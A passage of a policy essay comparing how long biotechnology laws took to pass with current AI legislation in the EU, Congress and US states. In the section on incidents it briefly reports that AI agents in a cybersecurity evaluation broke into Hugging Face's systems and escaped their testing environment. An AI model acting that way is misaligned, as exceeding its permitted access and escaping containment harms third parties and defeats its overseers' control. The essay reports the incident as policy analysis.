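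Theodosiou and Johnson describe what supporters of research did in the meantime. Three Cambridge researchers began writing to MPs and newspapers in November 1984, when they realised that a ban would stop their work. By November 1985 a formal campaign group, Progress, had the support of several disability charities. Its best argument was preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which a clinic tests an IVF embryo for an inherited disease before deciding whether to place it in the womb. Scientists had shown with rabbits in 1968 that a tested embryo could develop normally, but hardly anyone pursued the technique for people until 1986. Powell had challenged the scientists to name the research that his Bill would prevent, and Theodosiou and Johnson argue that this drove them to develop the technique. Five days before the Commons vote in 1990, a team at the Hammersmith Hospital in London announced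 the first pregnancy. Robert Winston, who led the team, believed that the news had decisively changed opinion in Parliament.

People could already follow the argument for embryo research in 1985. In a poll that April, 32 per cent of respondents favoured the research. When the pollsters asked opponents whether they would accept it if it helped to eliminate genetic diseases, nearly half changed their minds within the same interview, and support rose to 51 per cent. Pro-research MPs had used the same argument two months earlier in the debate on Powell's Bill. Showing that the benefit was real took until 1990, and opponents had a fair point when they complained in 1985 that the scientists were offering only vague conjectures.

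Some of the waiting was useful, mainly because experiments were going on during it. For part of the time Parliament was in effect waiting for a result, which weakens the premise that politics set how long deliberation took. The usefulness of those experiments also weakens the premise that deliberation governs the outcome only if development waits. In March 1985 an official warned Powell that genetic diagnosis would depend on further research, some of which his Bill might not allow. If embryo research had stopped in 1985 while Parliament deliberated, MPs would probably have voted in 1990 without the evidence that Winston thought decisive.

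A supporter of Powell would say instead that there was a majority for a ban in 1985, that the government let it lapse, and that researchers used the time to build a case and a lobby. The Duke of Norfolk complained in 1989 that "unethical deeds" were taking hold in medicine while ministers put off their Bill. On this view, the delay decided the question in favour of the people already doing the work. A law passed in 1985 would probably have been different. Whether the extra five years improved it depends partly on what one thinks of embryo research, so they cannot be counted simply as time that deliberation needed or that ministers wasted.

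The four years before the Warnock committee are harder to defend. According to Theodosiou and Johnson, the MRC called for an urgent review of its IVF policy in 1978 and decided to fund IVF research in 1982. Doctors' attitudes softened as healthy babies were born, but a committee could have taken evidence in the meantime.

### How long fast and slow laws lasted

If slow deliberation makes better law, laws that took longer to pass should need less correction. Major amendments are easy to date, but they are a crude sign of failure because a legislature may also amend a good law when the science advances.

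| Law | Time from start to statute | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Drug amendments, United States, 1962 | 3 months | The requirement to prove that a drug works still stands |
| Surrogacy Arrangements Act, Britain, 1985 | 1 year, from the Warnock report | Parliament kept the ban on commercial agencies when it revised fertility law in 2008 |
| Stem Cell Act, Germany, 2002 | 3 years 7 months | Parliament loosened the import rule in 2008 |
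| Genetic Engineering Act, Germany, 1990 | 6 years | Parliament revised it in 1993 |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, Britain, 1990 | 12 years 3 months | Parliament revised it in 2008 |

The British Act took longest and went eighteen years before a general revision, which fits the idea that longer deliberation produces more durable law. But Parliament had to correct its confidentiality rules in 1992 and widened the permitted purposes of research in 2001. *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families* argues that the Act's rules on donor conception now need fundamental reform, but finds that Warnock's views on counselling and on limiting how many families one donor can help create have become more important.

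The German genetic engineering law is an exception. It followed a long inquiry and a two-year consultation, but the Bundestag resolved to revise it in November 1992, less than two and a half years after it became law. The revision shortened the approval procedures and, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung des Ausschusses für Gesundheit* (1993), was meant to catch up with current knowledge and spare German research and industry a competitive disadvantage. Gloede and colleagues report that industry complained the Act had brought neither the legal certainty nor the public acceptance companies had hoped for.

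Two of the fastest laws were narrow and have lasted well. One banned a type of business that few people defended, and the other added a test to the existing system of drug approval. The British law on reproductive cloning is similar. The Hansard index shows that both Houses debated the Bill between 26 and 29 November 2001, and it was an Act by 12 December. Parliament replaced it in 2008 but kept the ban. A legislature can apparently act fast without much regret when it agrees on a single prohibition.

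How a law is written may matter more than speed or agreement. Newton told MPs in 1988 that the subject was moving too fast for a completely inflexible statute. The White Paper therefore proposed a licensing authority whose remit ministers could adjust by regulation, and it left many details to a code of practice. When stem cell research emerged ten years later, Britain could respond without a new Act. The same flexible statute, drafted in 1985, might have brought the same benefit five years sooner if Parliament had passed it.

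Five laws from three countries are too few to show whether slowness helps. They are also not independent, because the Warnock report led to two of them, Germany wrote its guidelines after reading the American ones, and European directives shaped the German statute. Replacing one law with another could reverse any pattern in the table, and a government could not use an average of these cases as the normal time for settling a new technology. But one counterexample is enough to disprove a universal claim, and the table has counterexamples to the claims that durable law always takes a decade and that long deliberation always produces durable law.

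## Whether AI law is passing through the same stages

A legislature follows the same procedures for AI as for embryo research. Committees have to hear witnesses, departments have to consult, and legislators have to find time to debate a bill once it is drafted. An election can stop all of this for months. Faster technology doesn't speed up any of these steps. This is the best argument for expecting AI law to take as long as biotechnology law did, because it applies even if the two technologies have nothing in common. It depends only on procedure having taken up most of the time in the earlier cases and taking about as long again.

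### How long ordinary procedure takes

Most European Union laws need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. According to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, the EU completed 415 such laws in the term from 2019 to 2024, and they took 20 months on average from proposal to signature. Laws that the two bodies settled at first reading took 17 months, while those that went to a second took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). Most of the bargaining happens in trilogues, closed meetings between negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the European Commission. Negotiators held 973 trilogues in the term, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025).

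These averages include only finished laws, which makes the EU look quicker than it is. In 2016, for example, the Commission proposed new rules on coordinating social security. National governments have twice rejected a text that negotiators had agreed, and the law was still unfinished when the term ended.

British inquiries take longer. Statutory inquiries that finished in the last five years took nearly five years on average, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*. Of the 46 inquiries that governments had set up since 2004, 30 had finished by January 2025, according to Twycross (2025), in *Public Inquiries*. But most statutory inquiries investigate a past disaster or injustice, and the people they question may have reasons to be unhelpful. The Institute for Government (2025) found that some witnesses had tried to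 obstruct investigations, that ministers struggled to find people to chair inquiries, and that inquiries often began without a clear purpose. Warnock's committee had the different job of recommending a law, and took two years. The Law Gazette reports that the government has now accepted that inquiries should have deadlines, so the average may fall.

In the United States, an agency often has to write detailed rules after Congress passes a law. *Workplace Safety and Health* (Government Accountability Office, 2012) examined 58 standards that the federal workplace regulator issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

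Another European figure suggests that procedure is not the main reason laws take so long. Laws passed under the Parliament's urgent procedure, which it used mostly for Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, took 1.7 months on average. All other laws averaged 24 months. The same institutions passed both kinds, so the formal steps can take only weeks. Disagreement, technical difficulty and competition for politicians' time account for most of the other 22 months.

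The urgent laws were narrow, often temporary, and supported by nearly every party. The Parliament also admits that speed sometimes prevented full democratic scrutiny. So 1.7 months can't be used to estimate how long a disputed AI law would need. But the figure does mean that anyone using the delay on one subject to predict the delay on another has to consider how much people will disagree about the new one, as well as count the stages.

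### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act went through every stage. The Commission published a white paper in February 2020, took comments until June, and proposed the law in April 2021. National governments agreed on their position about 20 months later, and the Parliament agreed on its own six months after that. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after another six months, and the final votes and signature took six more. The law therefore took 38 months from proposal to signature, nearly twice the average of 20 for non-urgent laws settled at first reading. Most developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, then had until August 2026 to comply. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that an amending law had moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The EU passed this postponement in only eight months.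 With the new dates, the lag from the proposal to the first high-risk duties is 79 months.

### Congress from the task force to December 2026

The US House of Representatives finished its inquiry faster than Warnock did. In February 2024, its leaders set up a task force of 24 members, split equally between the parties, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). The members met more than 100 experts and made 89 recommendations, Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) reports. They published their 273-page report on 17 December 2024, ten months after they started. Congress had only a few working days left that year, and NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* correctly called quick action unlikely.

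Over the next seventeen months, much of the argument was about who should regulate AI. Technology companies wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state laws on AI, because they would otherwise face different rules in each state. Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the 2025 budget law and then to the annual defence law, but failed both times, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026). The Senate rejected one broad version by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

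In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, while Congress made little progress on the subject (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In March 2026 the White House released a four-page framework for legislation. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* notes that the framework imposed no obligations and preempted no state laws. West German ministries had a similar dispute with state governments after the parliamentary inquiry of 1987.

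Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI bill on 4 June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies that had trained the most powerful models and earned more than $500 million a year would have to publish a safety plan for catastrophic risks and let independent auditors check every six months that they were following it. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. These duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, so politicians would have to deliberate again once they knew more.

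Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, after splitting up a draft that as many as eight committees would otherwise have had to consider. One co-sponsor, Scott Peters, said that researchers, experts and civil society groups had helped to improve it (the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) published his statement). Seven weeks is very short beside the eleven months of consultation in Britain. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

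The House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no further step by September. That month, Amodei and other heads of AI companies called for slower development, and 107 Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the coming recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, and most members left Washington until after the November election.

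*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" but still hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Democrats, who expected to control at least one chamber from January, seemed ready to wait, according to KIOS's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*.

They won both, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan then began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

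In early December, according to WPXI, members of Congress still had no clear consensus on preemption or on which ideas could make it into a final law. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

The United States has had some version of every stage that biotechnology law went through except a statute. The House held an inquiry, and Obernolte and Trahan consulted on a draft. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors, a rough equivalent of Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority. The accord is weaker in one respect, because the British body visibly supervised clinics for five years and nobody yet knows whether the accord will lead to anything similar.

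The share of time spent waiting and drafting was also similar, at about 60 per cent. Britain took 88 months to get from appointing an inquiry to introducing a government bill, and spent 53 of them waiting and drafting. The House took 29 months to get from setting up its task force to receiving the FRONTIER Act, and spent about 17 of them that way. With only two cases this could be a coincidence, and the American bill was easier to introduce because it came from two individual members rather than a government. Still, the comparison supports the claim that AI law is going through the same process. It weakens the inference that the process will take as long, because the House went through the same stages in a third of the time.

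### What the states did meanwhile

In February 2024, the same month that the House set up its task force, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a frontier AI bill that would have made developers test their largest models and take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and three months later Newsom signed a narrower law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

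New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months after members introduced it. The governor signed it in December, and it takes effect in January 2027. Trahan's office told Saxena that Illinois also has a frontier safety law and that the federal draft would replace all three.

| Place | Start | Milestone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | Signature, June 2024 | 3 years 2 months |
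| European Union | The same | First high-risk duties apply, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| US House | Leaders set up a task force, February 2024 | Task force's report, December 2024 | 10 months |
| US House | The same | FRONTIER Act introduced, July 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| US Congress | The same | Federal frontier AI statute | None by early December 2026 |
| California | Wiener's first bill, February 2024 | Statute signed, September 2025 | 1 year 8 months |
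| New York | RAISE Act introduced, March 2025 | Statute signed, December 2025 | 9 months |

California went through a bill, a veto, an expert inquiry and a second bill in twenty months. Anyone who thinks lawmaking on a new technology needs a decade has to explain this. The best explanation is that California and New York had an easier task. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in both states, so no rival party could block a bill. The laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and several developers already published safety plans voluntarily. A state also doesn't have to settle whether it is taking power away from other states.

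The state laws resemble the interim rules of the 1970s and 1980s because they give the largest developers some legal duties while Congress decides what to do. They may also delay a federal statute, as those rules probably did. Each new state law gives its supporters something to defend against preemption. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, told a panel in May 2026 that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits. But state laws also put pressure on Congress to act. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, gave this as one reason she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier.

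### Whether an incident can shorten the process

Congress passed the 1962 drug law three months after the thalidomide scandal reached American newspapers. If a shock can prompt AI legislation as quickly, the long lags in biotechnology are a poor guide to how long AI law will take.

The political scientist John Kingdon (1984), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, explains why this happens only occasionally. He describes three largely separate streams. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, meaning the public mood, elections and who holds office. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and someone with a proposal ready can get it adopted before the window closes. For example, Senator Kefauver's drug bill was already before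 the Senate when the thalidomide story broke.

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, explains why opportunities to legislate pass. In his issue-attention cycle, experts know about a problem before the public cares. Then some event alarms people, and they become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Gradually they realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Their interest declines and shifts to another issue. If he is right, voters may lose interest while a slow legislature is still consulting.

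In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When the FRONTIER Act appeared that same week, one of its sponsors cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment. The incident can't have produced the bill, because the draft was already seven weeks old, but it helped produce others. In September, two House members cited the attack when they announced a bill on controlling AI agents.

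No federal statute had followed by early December, more than four months after the attack. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was clear and proposals existed, but the politics were unfavorable. Trump said the claim that AI would take over was a hoax, and Johnson wanted companies to slow down voluntarily if they thought it necessary. The proposals were also not as far along as Kefauver's had been. Obernolte was still hoping for a first committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in September.

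It is too early to say that the window for legislation has closed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. If the new Congress passed a law by July 2027, the lag from the Hugging Face attack would be a year, which is four times as long as in the thalidomide case but much shorter than any biotechnology lag that ended in a statute. The evidence so far is that a dramatic incident produces bills within weeks, but whether a bill becomes law depends on who controls the agenda.

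Downs's cycle also raises a problem for people who want a pause so that Congress can catch up. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt all frontier development, argues that a pause would give a slow legislature time to write a good law. But a pause would probably also mean fewer alarming incidents, and without them members of Congress might turn to other business and take longer to pass a law. This would be less of a problem if the pause ended only when a law was in force, because AI companies would then have a strong reason to want one, though they would also have a reason to want it to be weak.

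### Polarised legislatures

Congress is more divided by party than it was when the biotechnology laws passed. Drew DeSilver of the Pew Research Center found in *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2022) that the House parties have had no ideological overlap since 2002, whereas in the early 1970s many Republicans were to the left of some Democrats. If this division slows lawmaking, AI law will take longer than the biotechnology laws did.

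Even with their comfortable new majorities in both chambers, Democrats cannot pass an AI law without Republican votes. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so the 56 Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him.

But AI doesn't yet divide Americans neatly by party. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump, spoke at the same event in September in favour of restricting the technology. Republicans are split over preemption because some defend states' right to make their own rules. These divisions are closer to the British dispute over embryo research than to an ordinary party fight, and they give Republican leaders a similar reason to avoid a vote.

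Britain settled that dispute with a free vote on alternative clauses. Congress could similarly hold a separate vote on preemption, but if it failed, companies that had accepted audits in exchange for a single national standard would not get that standard. Polarisation does not always slow a legislature down. It may speed up lawmaking where one party controls the government, as in California, because the majority does not need to negotiate with the other side.

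### Whether AI can speed up deliberation

AI might also shorten deliberation. A language model can already summarise thousands of consultation responses or write a first draft of a clause. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a system for the harder task of finding a position that people who disagree can accept.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues put more than 5,000 people in Britain into small groups and gave each group a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Everyone wrote down an opinion privately. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose one. Members then criticised it, and the first model wrote a revised version.

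In one experiment the researchers also asked a participant to act as mediator and write a rival statement. People preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. A further trial, with around 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, also brought groups closer together.

An official could run this kind of exercise with far more people than a committee can interview, and in much less time. But the participants never talked to each other, and nobody's job or party depended on the result. They were approving a short statement, whereas legislators have to agree on definitions, penalties and enforcement. The 56 to 44 preference over an amateur mediator is also modest. It isn't clear that the method would have helped people who thought embryo research was murder agree with people who thought it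 would prevent disease.

The tools would also shorten only part of the process. Consultation took 11 of the 99 months between the appointment of Warnock's committee and the British statute. If AI had made consultation instant and nothing else had changed, Parliament would have passed the law in December 1989 instead of November 1990. Help with drafting might have saved some of the other 53 months, but ministers spent much of that time avoiding a decision. Campaigners can also use the same tools to send officials thousands of different letters, which would make more work for a government that has promised to consider every response.

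## Breadth of application

The Warnock committee mainly had to decide what doctors and scientists could do with human embryos. A legislature that takes up AI has more issues to consider. In a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, mentioned young people's first jobs, household energy bills, farmers' water, extreme inequality, war, blackouts and terrorism. Bernie Sanders added privacy, children's mental health and the foundations of democracy, according to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026).

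Economists call a technology with this kind of reach a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, identified three features of such technologies: many industries use them, they keep improving, and they prompt those industries to invent things of their own. Their examples include the steam engine and the electric motor. The third feature makes these technologies hard to legislate for, because many of their effects depend on what other people later build. For example, a school's tutoring program and a bank's loan assessment software may run on the same AI model but raise different questions for different ministries and alarm different people.

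One argument for expecting AI to need longer deliberation is that it causes dozens of disputes, when a single dispute over embryos delayed British law for years. More subjects do mean more witnesses and more drafting, but committees can work at the same time, as the Bundestag's did on the West German genetic engineering draft.

The greater difficulty arises when every committee must finish before any part of a bill can become law. Suppose that each of eight committees has an independent 80 per cent chance of finishing within a year. The chance that all eight finish is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 per cent. Real committees answer to the same party leaders, so their chances are not independent, but one stubborn committee can still hold up the other seven. A broad bill also gives every interest group a reason to block all of it until the group gets its way on one clause.

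### Complexity and delay in European law

Hurka and Haag (2020), in *Policy complexity and legislative duration in the European Union*, tested whether complicated proposals take longer to become law. They studied 889 proposals that the European Commission made between 2009 and 2018, and measured each one's complexity by its size, the variety of its vocabulary, and its links to other provisions and other EU laws. They compared simple proposals, at the 5th percentile of each measure, with complex ones, at the 95th, controlling for institutional and political factors.

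*How policy complexity affects the duration of legislative negotiations in the EU* (Hurka and Haag, 2019) reports that the size of a legislative proposal strongly delayed its passage, an effect that peaked after roughly two years and then declined. Links to other laws had a much smaller effect. Oddly, after about two years, proposals in simple language became harder to finish than those in complex language. Some of the simple ones repeated the same formula giving the Commission power to fill in details later, and those powers were controversial. So a short AI bill that leaves the details to an agency may not pass quickly, even though flexibility served Britain well once its embryo law existed.

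*Legislative Duration in the European Union* (Hobmaier, 2023), a master's thesis that Hurka supervised, uses 2,413 laws proposed between 1999 and 2021 to estimate the delay. These laws took 499 days on average. The thesis models the rate at which pending proposals become law on any given day, and how that rate changes with a proposal's features, including its complexity and the number of policy areas it covers. In the model, each extra unit of complexity (slightly less than one standard deviation) multiplies the rate on day *t* by 0.083 × 1.433^(ln *t*). The table shows what the coefficients imply.

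| Days since the proposal | Change in the rate for one more unit of complexity | Change in the rate for one more policy area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% lower | 39% higher |
| 100 | 56% lower | 10% higher |
| 500 | 22% lower | 1% higher |
| 1,000 | No difference | 2% lower |

Complexity seriously hinders proposals in the first months but hardly matters after three years. Covering more policy areas, which is closer to what people mean by breadth, did not slow proposals down, and early on it was associated with faster passage. Perhaps a proposal with several subjects gives more governments something they want. Breadth therefore seems to delay a law mainly when it makes the text longer and more complicated. But Hobmaier's data include only proposals that became law, so they would miss the worst effect of breadth if the broadest proposals tend to fail.

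Political conflict could matter more than complexity. Hobmaier found that, after a certain time, highly complex proposals that caused little left-right conflict among governments were more likely to have passed than simple proposals that caused a lot. The British embryo bill fits this pattern, since its subject was fairly narrow but split the governing party. The number of interests involved may matter too. *Time is of the essence*, a later study of EU lawmaking, cites research by Rasmussen and Toshkov which found that consulting outside groups lengthened negotiations.

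### One draft and eight committees

The draft AI bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 covered safety rules for the largest models, as well as federal research funding, cybersecurity, classroom curriculum, teacher training, workforce programmes and AI-assisted fraud. Its sponsors divided it to avoid sending it to as many as eight House committees. Saxena reports that the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, while eleven other bills carried most of the package and cleared the House Science Committee in July.

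None of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte talked of recombining them for a single vote in December. Still, splitting them up achieved what he and Trahan wanted at the committee stage. It also helped separate the effect of breadth from that of disagreement, since the eleven bills on many subjects moved first while the one on a single subject was still waiting for a hearing.

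A dispute over preemption, in which AI's breadth of application mattered again, helped delay the FRONTIER Act. According to Trahan's office, the June draft would have overridden two California laws, one requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and the other on marking AI-generated content. Artists who want to know whether a company trained on their work have an interest in the first. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes it as barring new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The sponsors had removed training data from the dispute, but states still objected to losing power over safety.

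Breadth also produces arguments over who should deliberate, which an embryo bill does not usually require legislators to settle first. Hickenlooper wanted a Senate select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, one of the two leadership candidates, agreed that Congress needed a joint committee because AI "covers so many different areas", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The incoming chairman of the finance committee wanted to see details first, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues report that Van Hollen lost the leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who had not said what he thought of the idea.

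State legislatures have dealt with AI's breadth by passing many small laws. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. These laws show that legislatures can regulate a broad technology without first passing a comprehensive law. CCIA objects to the resulting patchwork, which its member companies have an interest in opposing.

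### How the United States divided biotechnology

Biotechnology, like AI, has broad applications. Genetic engineering led to new medicines, crops, pesticides and industrial microbes, and governments settled the law on each separately. The US government issued guidelines for laboratory research on genetic engineering in 1976. The Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium in 1980, and the Food and Drug Administration approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982 under existing drug law. Biotechnology therefore has no single deliberation time to compare with one for AI.

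The White House made this division official in the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which it proposed at the end of 1984 and published in final form on 26 June 1986 (Hoffmann, 1989). The framework relied mostly on existing statutes and sorted products by use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates engineered pesticides under the same law as other pesticides, according to its guide *Regulatory Framework*. The FDA and the agriculture department took other products, and the National Institutes of Health kept laboratory research. A committee coordinated the agencies but could only advise them. It also supplied shared definitions of a "new organism" and a "pathogen", which the Office of Science and Technology Policy called critical because they determined which organisms would need certain kinds of review.

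This took about eighteen months because Congress did not have to pass anything, but the existing laws left gaps. Fogelman noted that the law on toxic substances might not cover engineered organisms, because it was written for chemicals, and that the law on plant pests applied only to organisms that harmed plants. An interagency committee had concluded that existing statutes did not adequately cover biotechnology research. Three decades later, the National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) still discussed gaps and redundancies in the agencies' powers.

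A government could divide AI in the same way, with a medical regulator examining diagnostic software and a financial regulator examining AI systems that approve loans. But the Coordinated Framework worked best for products that arrived separately, each with a use that an agency recognised. A frontier model can help with a diagnosis, a loan and a cyberattack before anyone sells it for a particular purpose. Dividing AI by use would not cover the training of the model, which is what a pause would stop. Biotechnology's history therefore answers the argument from breadth for most uses of AI, but not for frontier development, which probably needs new legislation.

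### Settling only the training question

A pause on frontier development may require an answer only to a narrow question, such as whether and how companies may train systems above a compute threshold (a set amount of calculation used in training), and not to questions about schools, loans or farm water. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10^26 operations. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican co-sponsors, said it focused on "only the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If only the narrow question has to be settled, AI's breadth of application adds little to the time needed to deliberate.

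The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower still. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would require detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased model, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. Even a narrow question takes care to define, and four months after its introduction the bill was still in the only committee it had been sent to.

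Settling the training question may be hard while a society is still arguing about jobs and copyright, but some politicians want to try. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have Congress deal with catastrophic risks. Cruz, who opposed a new committee, hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure and outside audits. Britain set a precedent by banning commercial surrogacy before the dispute over embryo research was settled.

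Copyright is fairly easy to leave open. An illustrator can sue over the use of her drawings, and a court can award damages years later, whether or not the company had to pass a safety audit before training its next model. Jobs are harder to set aside. A call-centre worker who expects AI to replace her has a reason to support a ban on training, whatever she thinks about safety, and a patient hoping for new drugs has a reason to oppose it. Legislators can keep these hopes and fears mostly out of the debate if they ask only how companies may train powerful systems safely, but not if they ask whether companies may train them at all, because that decision affects everyone who would gain or lose from the systems.

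A temporary halt is easier to agree on than a permanent ban because it leaves the larger questions open, but politicians may still attach other demands to it. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, reports that Van Hollen proposed "enforceable guardrails today" and a long-term framework later. His immediate agenda covered safety, but also the cost of data centres, export controls and the finances of AI companies. A leader trying to win votes from many senators has good reason to address each of their concerns.

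Separating the training question also changes what the pause is for. People who want time for safety rules can accept a pause that ends when those rules exist, but this is harder to accept for people who want the public to decide what AI should be used for and who should benefit, because development would resume with those matters unsettled. Blue and Hogan criticised Asilomar for the same kind of narrowing. The narrow-question reply is therefore convincing against a long pause for safety legislation, but much less convincing against a pause for wider democratic deliberation.

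### Which milestones breadth delays

Breadth doesn't seem to delay an inquiry's report much. The House task force had to consider all of AI and still took less than half as long as Warnock's committee. But a broad inquiry can save time by treating each subject lightly, and many of the task force's recommendations still required legislation. Interim rules and rules under existing statutes can also come quickly, as the Coordinated Framework did, because each agency can start with the part it knows.

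A statute can avoid most of the delay only if it is narrow and its sponsors keep other subjects out of it. A comprehensive statute may never pass, and the United States still has none for biotechnology, four decades after it divided responsibility for the subject among its agencies.

A broad statute can also take longer to apply in full after it passes. The EU's AI Act banned a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began that August. Its rules for high-risk systems, which cover employers, schools and banks, were postponed until December 2027. A pause that lasted until those developers had legal duties could have ended more than two years before one that lasted until the whole Act applied.

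## Speed of development and adoption

People who say that AI moves too fast for biotechnology's delays to be a guide may mean that AI systems gain abilities quickly, that people adopt them quickly, or that the systems will soon do serious harm. These speeds can differ widely. For example, a company can train a very capable model that nobody outside it has used, and a billion people can use a model that does little damage. Lawmakers regulating AI in schools have to keep up with adoption, while those regulating frontier training have to act before the harm they want to prevent occurs.

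### Capability, adoption and harm

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It pays skilled programmers and security specialists to attempt a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to the model. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are tidier than ordinary work.

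In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model.

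In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in November with longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

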